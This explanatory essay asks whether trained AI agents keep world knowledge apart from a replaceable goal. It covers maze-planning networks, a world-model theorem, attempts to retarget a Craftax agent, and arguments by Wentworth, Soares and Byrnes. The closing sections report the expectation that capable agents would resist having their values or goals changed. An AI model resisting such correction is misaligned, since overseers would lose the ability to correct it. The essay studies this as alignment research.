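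Jensen, who works at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, compares this in an article from the centre to how the brain infers the present scene from partial information. Given a goal and knowledge of what can follow what, the network fills in the steps between. When the agent moves, the whole plan shifts forward by one delay.

This is goal-agnostic planning by design, and the reward input is a goal slot. Jensen and colleagues compared it with two simpler agents on four tasks, all in mazes on a 4-by-4 grid:

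| Task | Model-free values | SR | Spacetime attractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One goal that never moves | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it |
| A goal that moves between trials | Fails | Solves it | Solves it |
| A goal that also moves during each trial | Fails | Fails | Solves it |
| A random reward, from −1 to 1, for every place at every step | Fails | Fails | Solves it |

In the last task, the "reward landscape", the agent has six moves to collect as much reward as it can, so it may have to pass up a good square now to reach a better one later.

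The SR agent used a table for random movement, so no old goal could have affected the table. The agent struggles with moving goals because the table records how often it will be in each place but not when. This problem comes as much from how the states are defined as from the method. Jensen and colleagues accept that an SR with a separate state for each place at each time could handle rewards that change during a trial, and would probably do well with a single moving goal. They are less sure about the reward landscape, where a table for random movement undervalues a very good square surrounded by bad ones, as it undervalued the good branch in the six-state example.

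### What the networks learned

The trained networks were ordinary recurrent networks, in which any unit can influence any other. The main analysis used five, each with 800 units and its own maze. Each network received the agent's position, the walls and a full list of the rewards for every place at every step. Over some 40 million trials per network, training adjusted the weights until the network produced the move that a perfect planner would make next. Training also penalised large weights and strong firing, but it did not require the networks to represent any move after the next one. The reward input stopped before the first move, so each network had to keep what it needed in its own activity.

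The networks trained on the reward landscape nonetheless represented the path ahead before the agent set off. Decoders could predict the agent's location at each later step from the networks' activity, even for starting positions not used to fit the decoders. A decoder fitted at one moment to predict the agent's location two steps later also worked at other moments, as expected if the plan moves along a conveyor belt.

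Jensen and colleagues used the network's weights to work out how strongly the activity for each place at one step drove the activity for each place at the next. These strengths had a correlation of 0.91 with the connections between places in the network's own maze, compared with 0.72 for control mazes. The evidence is the difference between the two correlations, since the control figure is probably so high because all the mazes were 4-by-4 grids with different walls and shared many connections. As in the designed version, the position input went to the part of the activity that represented the present, and the reward input for each future step went to the part that represented that step.

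So the network stored the maze in its weights and the goal in its activity, although the engineers had specified only the inputs and the correct moves. This fits the training, in which the maze stayed the same for millions of trials while the rewards changed every time, so the weights had no particular goal to encode.

The team also trained networks with a new arrangement of walls on every trial, and these did nearly as well as networks trained on a single maze. They represented future moves between places instead of future places, and the input for a wall suppressed moves through it. The weights held a general grid, while the activity held the current maze, which had become something like another setting. Where a network stores information seems to depend more on how often that information changed during training than on whether it describes the world or the goal.

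The same study shows that a network can easily learn to take new goals without learning this kind of planner. Networks trained on goals that moved only between trials, or on a single moving goal, did not reliably form an explicit representation of the future. Most represented whether they would visit a place at some point, but not when. One of the moving-goal networks did form a representation of the future that generalised, but it failed badly on the reward landscape. The networks trained on the reward landscape could also solve the simpler tasks.

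The networks trained with a new goal on each trial would pass a behavioural test of similar goals but fail if given a different kind of goal, such as being in a certain place at a certain time. Simpler solutions need fewer units and weaker connections, so the penalty on firing and weights favours them whenever they are good enough. Networks with fewer than about 300 units failed entirely on the reward landscape. Training on varied goals is therefore not enough to produce a general planner if a simpler method can handle all of them.

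In a maze with two good paths, Jensen and colleagues also pushed a network's activity towards one place on the second-best path. A weak push had no effect, but a strong one switched the whole plan to the second path, including steps the researchers had not touched. When the push stopped, the trained network went back to the better path, while the designed version stayed on the worse one. The push had evidently changed the trained network's plan without changing whatever made it prefer the first path. This is a good reason to distinguish plans from goals in brain experiments too, because an animal that briefly heads the wrong way after stimulation may still have its old goal.

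### How much of the plan is already in the input?

In the reviews eLife published with the March 2026 version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, one reviewer objected that the study does not address how the reward inputs arise. These inputs specify what each place will be worth at each future moment. Most of the planning might already be in them, and the network might only be learning to process a sequence of actions it has been given.

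This goes too far for the reward landscape, because the networks must have combined the rewards with the maze's layout. The rewards are random and independent, so the list of rewards doesn't contain a path, and the best path also depends on the walls. The networks made mistakes only when the best two moves were close in value, and long-run value predicted their choices better than immediate reward did.

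But the objection is right about the other half of the problem. To catch a moving target, an agent has to predict where the target will be, and here the input supplied that information. In one of the team's own simulations, the designed planner could reliably find paths of 15 moves in a 10-by-10 maze, and sometimes paths of 30, but only without noise and with the reward input switched off for every step before the goal came within reach. Timing the input this way requires knowing how far away the goal is, which a planner would normally have to find out.

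Jensen and colleagues reply that reward information comes from several sources. A chess player knows what checkmate looks like, other goals come as instructions, and many have to be inferred from events. They suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus might select a goal, which a spacetime attractor in the medial prefrontal cortex would then receive as input. This would fit the recordings in which orbitofrontal cells signalled a rat's next destination. The final version of the paper, published in October 2026, still assumes that the network receives the true rewards. It describes a mechanism by which a planner could use a goal given as input, but the experimenters supply that input.

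The format also limits which goals it can express. A list of rewards for places and times can't distinguish walkers who have already bought coffee from those who haven't, and neither can a plain map of places. For a door that opens only after the agent has fetched a key, Jensen and colleagues propose that the cells that represent being at the key could enable the later move through the door, but they did not build this.

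The reviewers also doubted that the network is an attractor, a network whose activity settles into a stable pattern and stays there. The final version states that the plan depends on continuing input, and shows that when the reward input stops, the plan fades into diffuse activity around the agent's position. This helps a planner that has to work with any goal, because a plan should not persist after its goal is gone.

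Another reviewer thought that networks trained on any task with a fixed number of steps might develop similar representations of time. The failures on the simpler tasks are partial evidence against this, because those networks were also limited to six steps. The same reviewer also objected that the plans were short, which is harder to answer. Jensen and colleagues point out that people rarely plan more than six or seven steps ahead at one level of detail. They also linked two spacetime attractors, so that one planned a route between regions and set the goals for the other. This let the agent plan a trip of 40 moves, although the researchers had drawn the regions themselves.

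The networks learned by copying a perfect planner, which no animal has available to copy. Jensen and colleagues expect that learning from reward would give similar results but have not tested this.

An earlier network did learn from reward, and it planned by imagining one path at a time. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024), an agent could either move or pause to sample a sequence of moves from its own policy. It learned to pause when thinking was worth the delay, and its imagined paths resembled hippocampal replay in rodents. In the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *What's going on in our brains when we plan?*, Mattar describes the prefrontal cortex as a simulator that tries out actions on a map in the hippocampus. But because the imagined moves come from the agent's own policy, its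 current habits and goals narrow the search, and it will seldom imagine a route that it would be very unlikely to take.

### What success with many goals proves

Looking inside a network is laborious and gives an answer for that network only. Richens and colleagues instead proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

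The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

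The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens with some unknown probability p each time the agent pushes it. The agent's goal is either to step left first and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or to step right first and then have it open more than k times. A competent agent chooses the option more likely to succeed. If p is 0.7, it will step right when k is 50 and left when k is 90, switching at about 70. An observer can therefore estimate p by varying k and watching only the agent's first step. Doing the same for every action in every state recovers the whole model.

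The error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push counts as two sub-goals, getting to the door and seeing what happens, so 100 pushes and the first step make a depth of 201. With p = 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the true value. Agents that can handle deeper goals must have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate results need no model.

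The theorem's conditions are strict, but the method seems to work even when an agent violates them. The agents in the 20-state environment failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. The version for random choices requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between left and right would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent without knowing anything about the door.

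The theorem can't show that training creates a separate place for the goal, because the goal is an input from the start. It defines the agent as a function that takes a history and a goal and returns an action.

The theorem also leaves open how the agent stores its knowledge. An agent could look up its moves in an enormous table that lists the best action for every possible history and goal. It would meet all the conditions, and an observer could recover a perfect model of the world from its choices. But the table contains no planner and no map that someone could correct in one place. If the door became stiffer, someone would have to rewrite entries for a vast number of goals. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

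The goals in the proof are also unusual. The agent must return to the same spot repeatedly and bet on how many times an outcome will occur, which is a good test of its knowledge of probabilities but is nothing like finding a detour. Success with new goals also does not imply success in a changed environment. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with their earlier one to show that adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

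Still, the theorem shows that a handful of goal-specific habits, with no information about the world behind them, could not succeed across so many goals. If an agent is that flexible, it contains that information somewhere, even if the information is mixed in with its goals.

### Trying to change an agent's goal

Most reinforcement learning agents have no input for a goal. They learn to maximise one reward, so whatever they pursue must be somewhere in their activity or weights. The undated study *Searching for Goals* tried to redirect one such agent. The study was inspired by johnswentworth's idea of a general search process whose target people could replace.

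The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and earn rewards for many achievements. The researchers chose the game because it seemed likely to encourage long-range reasoning that could serve many goals. The agent was a transformer, the type of network language models use, with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

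They first looked for the goal in the agent's activity by fitting linear probes, simple decoders that use one direction in the activity, to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that had only the game's raw observations as input. Pushing the activity along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The first of these results is weak evidence on its own. If the screen makes it obvious what to do next, a probe of the agent's activity can hardly do better than a probe of the screen, whether or not the agent represents its goal. The failure to steer the agent is stronger evidence, but only about goals that the researchers thought of and directions that a linear probe can find.

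The researchers had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each for one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or building bridges across water. They penalised changes to the weights, so that only the most useful ones would change much. Then they copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, were enough to make the original agent perform as well on the new reward as the copy trained for it.

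This is far from a goal slot, although it looks like a swapped goal. The agent had to relearn before it could follow each new goal, with training equal to 5 per cent of its original training. The researchers also found no common set of weights that they could set to any goal. Different goals had their own weights, and the agent had already earned rewards for most of these goals in the normal game. Copying the weights for gathering coal may simply have strengthened a habit of gathering nearby coal.

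The study concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which people can at least partly redirect, but no long-range planning that they can point at a new target. This is one small agent, and its reward scheme stayed the same throughout training, so it had little need to develop anything else. In the mazes of Jensen and colleagues, the rewards changed on every trial and arrived through their own input, and a separation did appear.

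Studies of other agents have given more encouraging results on parts of the question. *Searching for Goals* describes a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues of a maze-solving agent. The agent internally represented a feature only loosely related to the intended goal, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. Taufeeque and colleagues, and Bush and colleagues, found that a network trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban plans by searching both forwards and backwards, but the game provides no practical way to test whether that search would work for another goal.

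Agents built on language models usually receive their goal as text, so a user can change it by typing a new instruction. *Searching for Goals* suggests that such agents may be easier to redirect, because their training text could have taught them about almost any goal people might give them. An agent might use that knowledge to plan afresh, or it might draw on a very large number of familiar solutions. Changing the instruction halfway through a task would help to distinguish these possibilities, provided the new goal requires a step that the agent had good reason to reject under the old one. For comparison, a second agent could start from the same point in the task with only the new goal. If the first agent kept avoiding the step while the second took it, the old goal would still be shaping the first agent's plan, much as it did for the people in the castle game who overlooked an exit they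 had once dismissed.

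## The argument from brains to trained agents

The inference from brains to trained AI agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Brains store world knowledge separately from the animal's current goal, and plan by combining the two.
2. They do so because this design is efficient for a creature with many goals.
3. Training an artificial agent on many goals puts similar pressure on its design.
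4. Trained agents will therefore tend to contain a general planner with a goal slot, which people could overwrite.

This is an argument by analogy, so at best it makes the conclusion more likely. How much more depends on whether the causes that shaped brains also operate when engineers train a network.

### One design, perhaps found only once

The evidence for a map that stays readable when the goal changes is fairly good, at least for small changes. Golipour and colleagues' position decoder still worked after the rewarded well moved. But the conclusion is about a planner, which also needs machinery that can use the map for any goal, and a goal signal that this machinery follows when someone changes it. The experiments that disrupted goal signals in rats did not insert a new destination to test whether planning would follow it.

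Rats, mice and people inherited much of their brain plan from the same ancestors, so they shouldn't be counted as three separate cases. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, suggests that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a simple learning system steered by inborn circuits. Fruit flies may share it, which would make it older still. If so, evolution may have found the design only once, and one case is weak evidence of how easily another process would find it.

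### Efficiency and other reasons for separation

The efficiency premise holds up well for an animal with enough goals. In a town with 1,000 junctions, each with four streets leading out, a map needs 4,000 entries, one for each street out of a junction. A habit for reaching one destination needs only 1,000, one turn for each junction. A walker with three regular destinations therefore stores less by learning three habits, and never has to search for a route. With five destinations the map is smaller, and for someone who might go to any junction, the habits would need a million entries. When a street closes, a walker with a map corrects two entries instead of revising every habit that used the street.

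Separation would be useful for this reason, but it may have arisen for another. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and holds no useful knowledge at birth. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the inborn drives and reactions. Mice, for example, run from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it may be a bird. The genome cannot attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because nothing determines in advance which cortical cells will come to represent such shapes. The mouse therefore needs a second, inborn detector.

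On this account, drives are separate from learned knowledge because genes cannot refer to what an animal has not yet learned. Even a creature with a single drive would need this separation. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, can change every weight at any stage, so it can tie what the network pursues to anything the network has learned. To the extent that the genome's limits explain the separation in brains, they give no reason to expect it in networks.

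Byrnes's division does not explain a split between a hippocampal map and a prefrontal goal signal, since both areas belong to the Learning Subsystem. Efficiency is a more plausible explanation. But separation also has drawbacks. According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the thirsty rats failed to work harder for sugar water because the subsystem that had learned how to get the drink was not yet connected to the one built to value it.

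### The case for general-purpose search

John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, argues that training favours a planner that can take any goal. He starts with the example of Benito, who within a couple of years had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and moderate online debates, among other jobs. Benito did most of these jobs only once, and did them decently. People can evidently find a plan for a goal they have never had before, and Wentworth calls a process that does this general-purpose search.

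No planner can examine every possible plan, so it needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. Wentworth argues that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. If so, a planner can reuse them when its goal changes, instead of starting with almost no guidance. For example, a person with a crowded calendar does well to find a free time first and settle the details later, whether they are planning a shopping trip, a workout or a holiday. The same few constraints, such as limited time and money, affect nearly everything that person tries to do.

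A planner can also make heuristics as it needs them by relaxing the problem: it ignores most of the constraints, solves what is left and uses the solution as a guide. Without its walls, a maze has a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a quick estimate of the distance still to go. The route-finding program A* uses estimates of this kind. At each step it explores the junction n with the lowest

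f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled to reach n and h(n) is, for example, the straight-line distance from n to the destination. If the destination moves, the values of h change but the rule for computing them does not.

Other heuristics depend more on the agent's goal. In chess, "keep your queen" helps a player who wants to win and hinders one who wants to lose quickly. The fact behind it, that a queen controls many squares, is useful to both. An agent that has only played to win may have learned this fact, or it may have learned only a tendency to protect its queen, which would get in the way of a new goal such as losing quickly.

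Wentworth expects training to find general search because training favours compact solutions. If a solution uses only some of a network's weights, the rest can take almost any value, so more settings of the weights produce that solution and training is more likely to reach one of them. When the problems are varied enough, a few general parts are more compact than many specialised ones. Planning also consists largely of smaller planning problems. For example, a driver going from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route to San Francisco. An agent that uses the same search for each stage needs one that accepts new targets.

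In a comment on Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov accepted the point about making heuristics but rejected the one about compactness. Training often penalises large weights, which is different from favouring short descriptions. If most weights were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but Vendrov put the practical limit at a factor of about two. Vendrov also thought that the argument from smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same step repeatedly, and not to transformers. That objection is weaker for today's language models, which can write out their reasoning and use each step as input to the next.

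Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, offered a reason that doesn't depend on compactness. Agents in the real world keep meeting situations they cannot have memorised a response to, and if failure is fatal, only agents that can work out a response survive. This argument avoids Vendrov's objections, but it supports flexible planning in general, and a planner with a permanent, built-in goal could be just as flexible.

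### Subgoals and tangled minds

Even an agent with a general search might not store its final goal in one place. If it uses the same search for every stage of a trip, the target keeps changing: first Seattle, then San Francisco, then the nearest petrol station. Overwriting the petrol station would cause a detour, after which the agent would return to its larger plan. Wentworth's reply is to replace only the outermost target and let the search keep setting its own subgoals. That works if the agent stores its final objective in the same form as its subgoals, but an agent that has had one objective throughout training may never have stored it as a target.

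In the same discussion, Wentworth thought that someone who could read and edit a human brain could retarget an adult's planning. He expected the result to be quite different from a normal human, because most people act mainly on stored solutions and seldom use their general search. The other participant, who expected heavily specialised systems in which search plays a minor role, thought the retargeting would not work.

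Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first minds that people build to be a mess of interconnected parts, with no clean slot for a goal that the rest of the mind serves. What such a mind ended up doing would depend on how it resolved its internal conflicts. Developers would need to understand cognition well enough to give it even a rough goal slot that stayed stable as it reflected on itself. Soares thinks they are very unlikely to reach that understanding unless they deliberately look for designs they can understand and aim. He thinks a full superintelligence would have organized itself around a particular goal, probably with a cleaner internal structure too, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

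### Byrnes's slot for the reward function

Byrnes limits his prediction of a reward function slot to AI that works like a brain. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. In his account, the cortex learns a model of the world and generates possible thoughts and plans, while other areas, mainly in the striatum, learn to predict how good each one is. Inborn drives train those predictions and can overrule them. Byrnes traces all human desires, including compassion and a wish for justice, directly or indirectly to these drives.

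Byrnes says programmers might fill the slot with, for example, a drive to invent a better solar cell or increase a company's bank balance. He considers it an open problem what to write there to make the AI care whether people live or die.

An explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, is not in that slot. It develops from the drives and what the agent has learned, and is made of the agent's own concepts. A programmer can write the reward function before the agent knows anything, but to overwrite the goal of getting out of debt, the programmer would first have to find the agent's concept of debt, and then its concept of whatever should replace it. Even a perfectly separate goal slot would therefore be hard to use without understanding the agent's map.

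Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's account a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature. The essay's author had earlier proposed a related idea, that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain, which train different parts of the cortex.

None of these predictions about AI depends on place cells or prefrontal goal signals. Wentworth argues from everyday planning, search programs and the way training works, and Soares argues from general views about minds and engineering. Byrnes draws heavily on neuroscience, but mostly on the hypothalamus, brainstem and striatum. As an example of comparing plans one after another, Byrnes cites recordings of rats that seemed to imagine each arm of a maze in turn. The later work on alternating theta sweeps makes that example less convincing. All three would still keep most of their reasons if the hippocampal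 map turned out to be thoroughly mixed with goals.

### Where training differs from nature

An animal's needs change by the hour, whereas many agents have the same objective throughout training. A rat that could look only for food would die of thirst, but an agent with one fixed objective loses nothing if that objective shapes everything it learns. The best counterargument is that a fixed objective still produces changing targets. In a game like Minecraft, an agent needs wood, then a table, then stone, so a planner that accepted any of these as a target would be useful. But changing targets don't make it useful to keep a replaceable record of the objective they all serve. And if the same few targets keep recurring, stored routines may be enough without a planner, as they seem to have been for the Craftax agent.

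Brains also contain several structures that learn in different ways. An area that learns by predicting what the animal will see next corrects its errors about the world, so there is less pressure for it to encode what the animal wants. In a network trained end to end, training adjusts every weight to improve one measure of success, and knowledge takes whatever form best improves that measure. Yet ordinary networks trained this way developed something like the spacetime attractor, with the maze in their weights and the goal in their activity, so keeping the two apart does not require separate structures.

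Developers also train language models in stages, first to predict text and later with reinforcement learning, which is a little like having two learning rules, but both stages change the same weights. The first stage does not produce a goal-free map. People wrote the text while pursuing their own goals, so a model that predicts their words learns what they tended to do as well as how the world works.

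It is also unclear whether training is more like evolution or like learning within an animal's lifetime. If it is like evolution, the brain is an example of what a long search can produce unaided. Learning within a lifetime, however, starts with a brain already divided into parts and only fills them in. Byrnes compares training in brain-like AI to lifetime learning, with the genome corresponding to the programmers' code. On that view, separation in brains would suggest what programmers should build in, but would be much weaker evidence of what training produces by itself.

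A defender of the analogy can answer that an ordinary network starts with random weights and few built-in divisions, so training has to do some of what evolution did for brains. That is fair, but evolution worked under a tighter limit. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes cannot specify each connection and must rely on general rules, whereas training sets every weight individually. The pressure towards compactness in Wentworth's argument may therefore have been much stronger in evolution. The comparison with evolution is also not wholly reassuring, because evolution selected rats for leaving descendants but gave them an appetite for salt and other drives, with no concept of descendants.

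Language-model agents receive their goals in a prompt, which has no counterpart in rats. Thirst reaches a rat's brain through dedicated circuits, whereas a user's instruction reaches the model as text, along with documents, search results and any instructions they contain. The model has to identify which words state its goal. But people receive many of their goals in words too. Benito heard about the housing problem in the same way as other information, and still made it a goal. A prompted model is therefore more like a person with a new assignment than a rat with a new need. This similarity is in behaviour, so it doesn't show that the model has a general planner. Byrnes regards language models and reinforcement learning agents as profoundly different classes of algorithm, and warns against drawing conclusions about one from the other.

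### Which agents the analogy fits

The analogy between brains and trained agents is strongest when the agent's training resembles the conditions in which an animal would benefit from keeping its knowledge of the world separate from its goals. In those conditions, new goals come up often, the world stays much the same, and there are too many combinations of situation and goal to memorise.

| Kind of agent | How well the analogy fits | Main reason |
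| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns a world model by prediction and gets varied new goals as input | Best | Its knowledge has to serve many goals, and the goal arrives separately |
| Brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes describes | Well for drives, uncertain for learned goals | Programmers write the reward function, but goals develop through learning |
| Language model with its goal in a prompt | Fairly well for tasks, uncertain for the mechanism | It takes many goals, but through the same channel as other information |
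| Learns actions directly from one fixed reward | Worst | It never needs to exchange its objective for another |

Designers supplied an input slot for the goal even for the agents in the first row. The analogy therefore supports expecting the network to keep its knowledge reusable, but it adds little evidence that such a slot would develop if nobody had provided one.

### A new task or new values

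When a manager asks an assistant to book a different hotel, the assistant changes plans at once. The assistant does this because of values that stay the same, perhaps a wish to be helpful or to keep the job. If the manager asks for help with a fraud, the same assistant may refuse, or pretend to agree. An agent can therefore be very good at switching between tasks and still use separate values to decide which tasks to pursue.

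Most of the animal experiments on cognitive maps test a new destination. Switching a rat from hunger to thirst is a deeper change, but the rat still has the same set of drives.

Byrnes describes a way to change an agent's motives without retraining it. Suppose an agent learns separate value predictions for two parts of its reward, curiosity and obedience, and adds them up to choose a plan. Plan A scores 8 for curiosity and 1 for obedience, and plan B scores 2 and 6. With equal weights, the agent prefers A by 9 to 8. If the programmers double the weight on obedience, it immediately prefers B by 14 to 10, without any new experience. Byrnes compares this to nausea, which can make even planning to eat cake unpleasant. The method has the same weakness as successor features, though. The agent learned both sets of predictions while behaving according to the old weights, so they may be wrong about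 plans that make sense only under the new ones.

Rewriting the reward function itself works more slowly, because the agent keeps judging plans by the values it has already learned. Byrnes gives the example of people who know that cocaine would produce intense feelings but don't crave it because they have never taken it. Similarly, an agent could know that its programmers now reward something new and still not want it.

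An agent that cares about some future outcome might also try to stop people from changing what it cares about, because it can foresee that the change would make that outcome less likely. Byrnes and Soares both expect capable agents of this kind to resist. An agent that cares about doing whatever task people give it has no such reason to resist a new task. So even if people can easily give an agent new tasks, that is poor evidence that they could also change its values.
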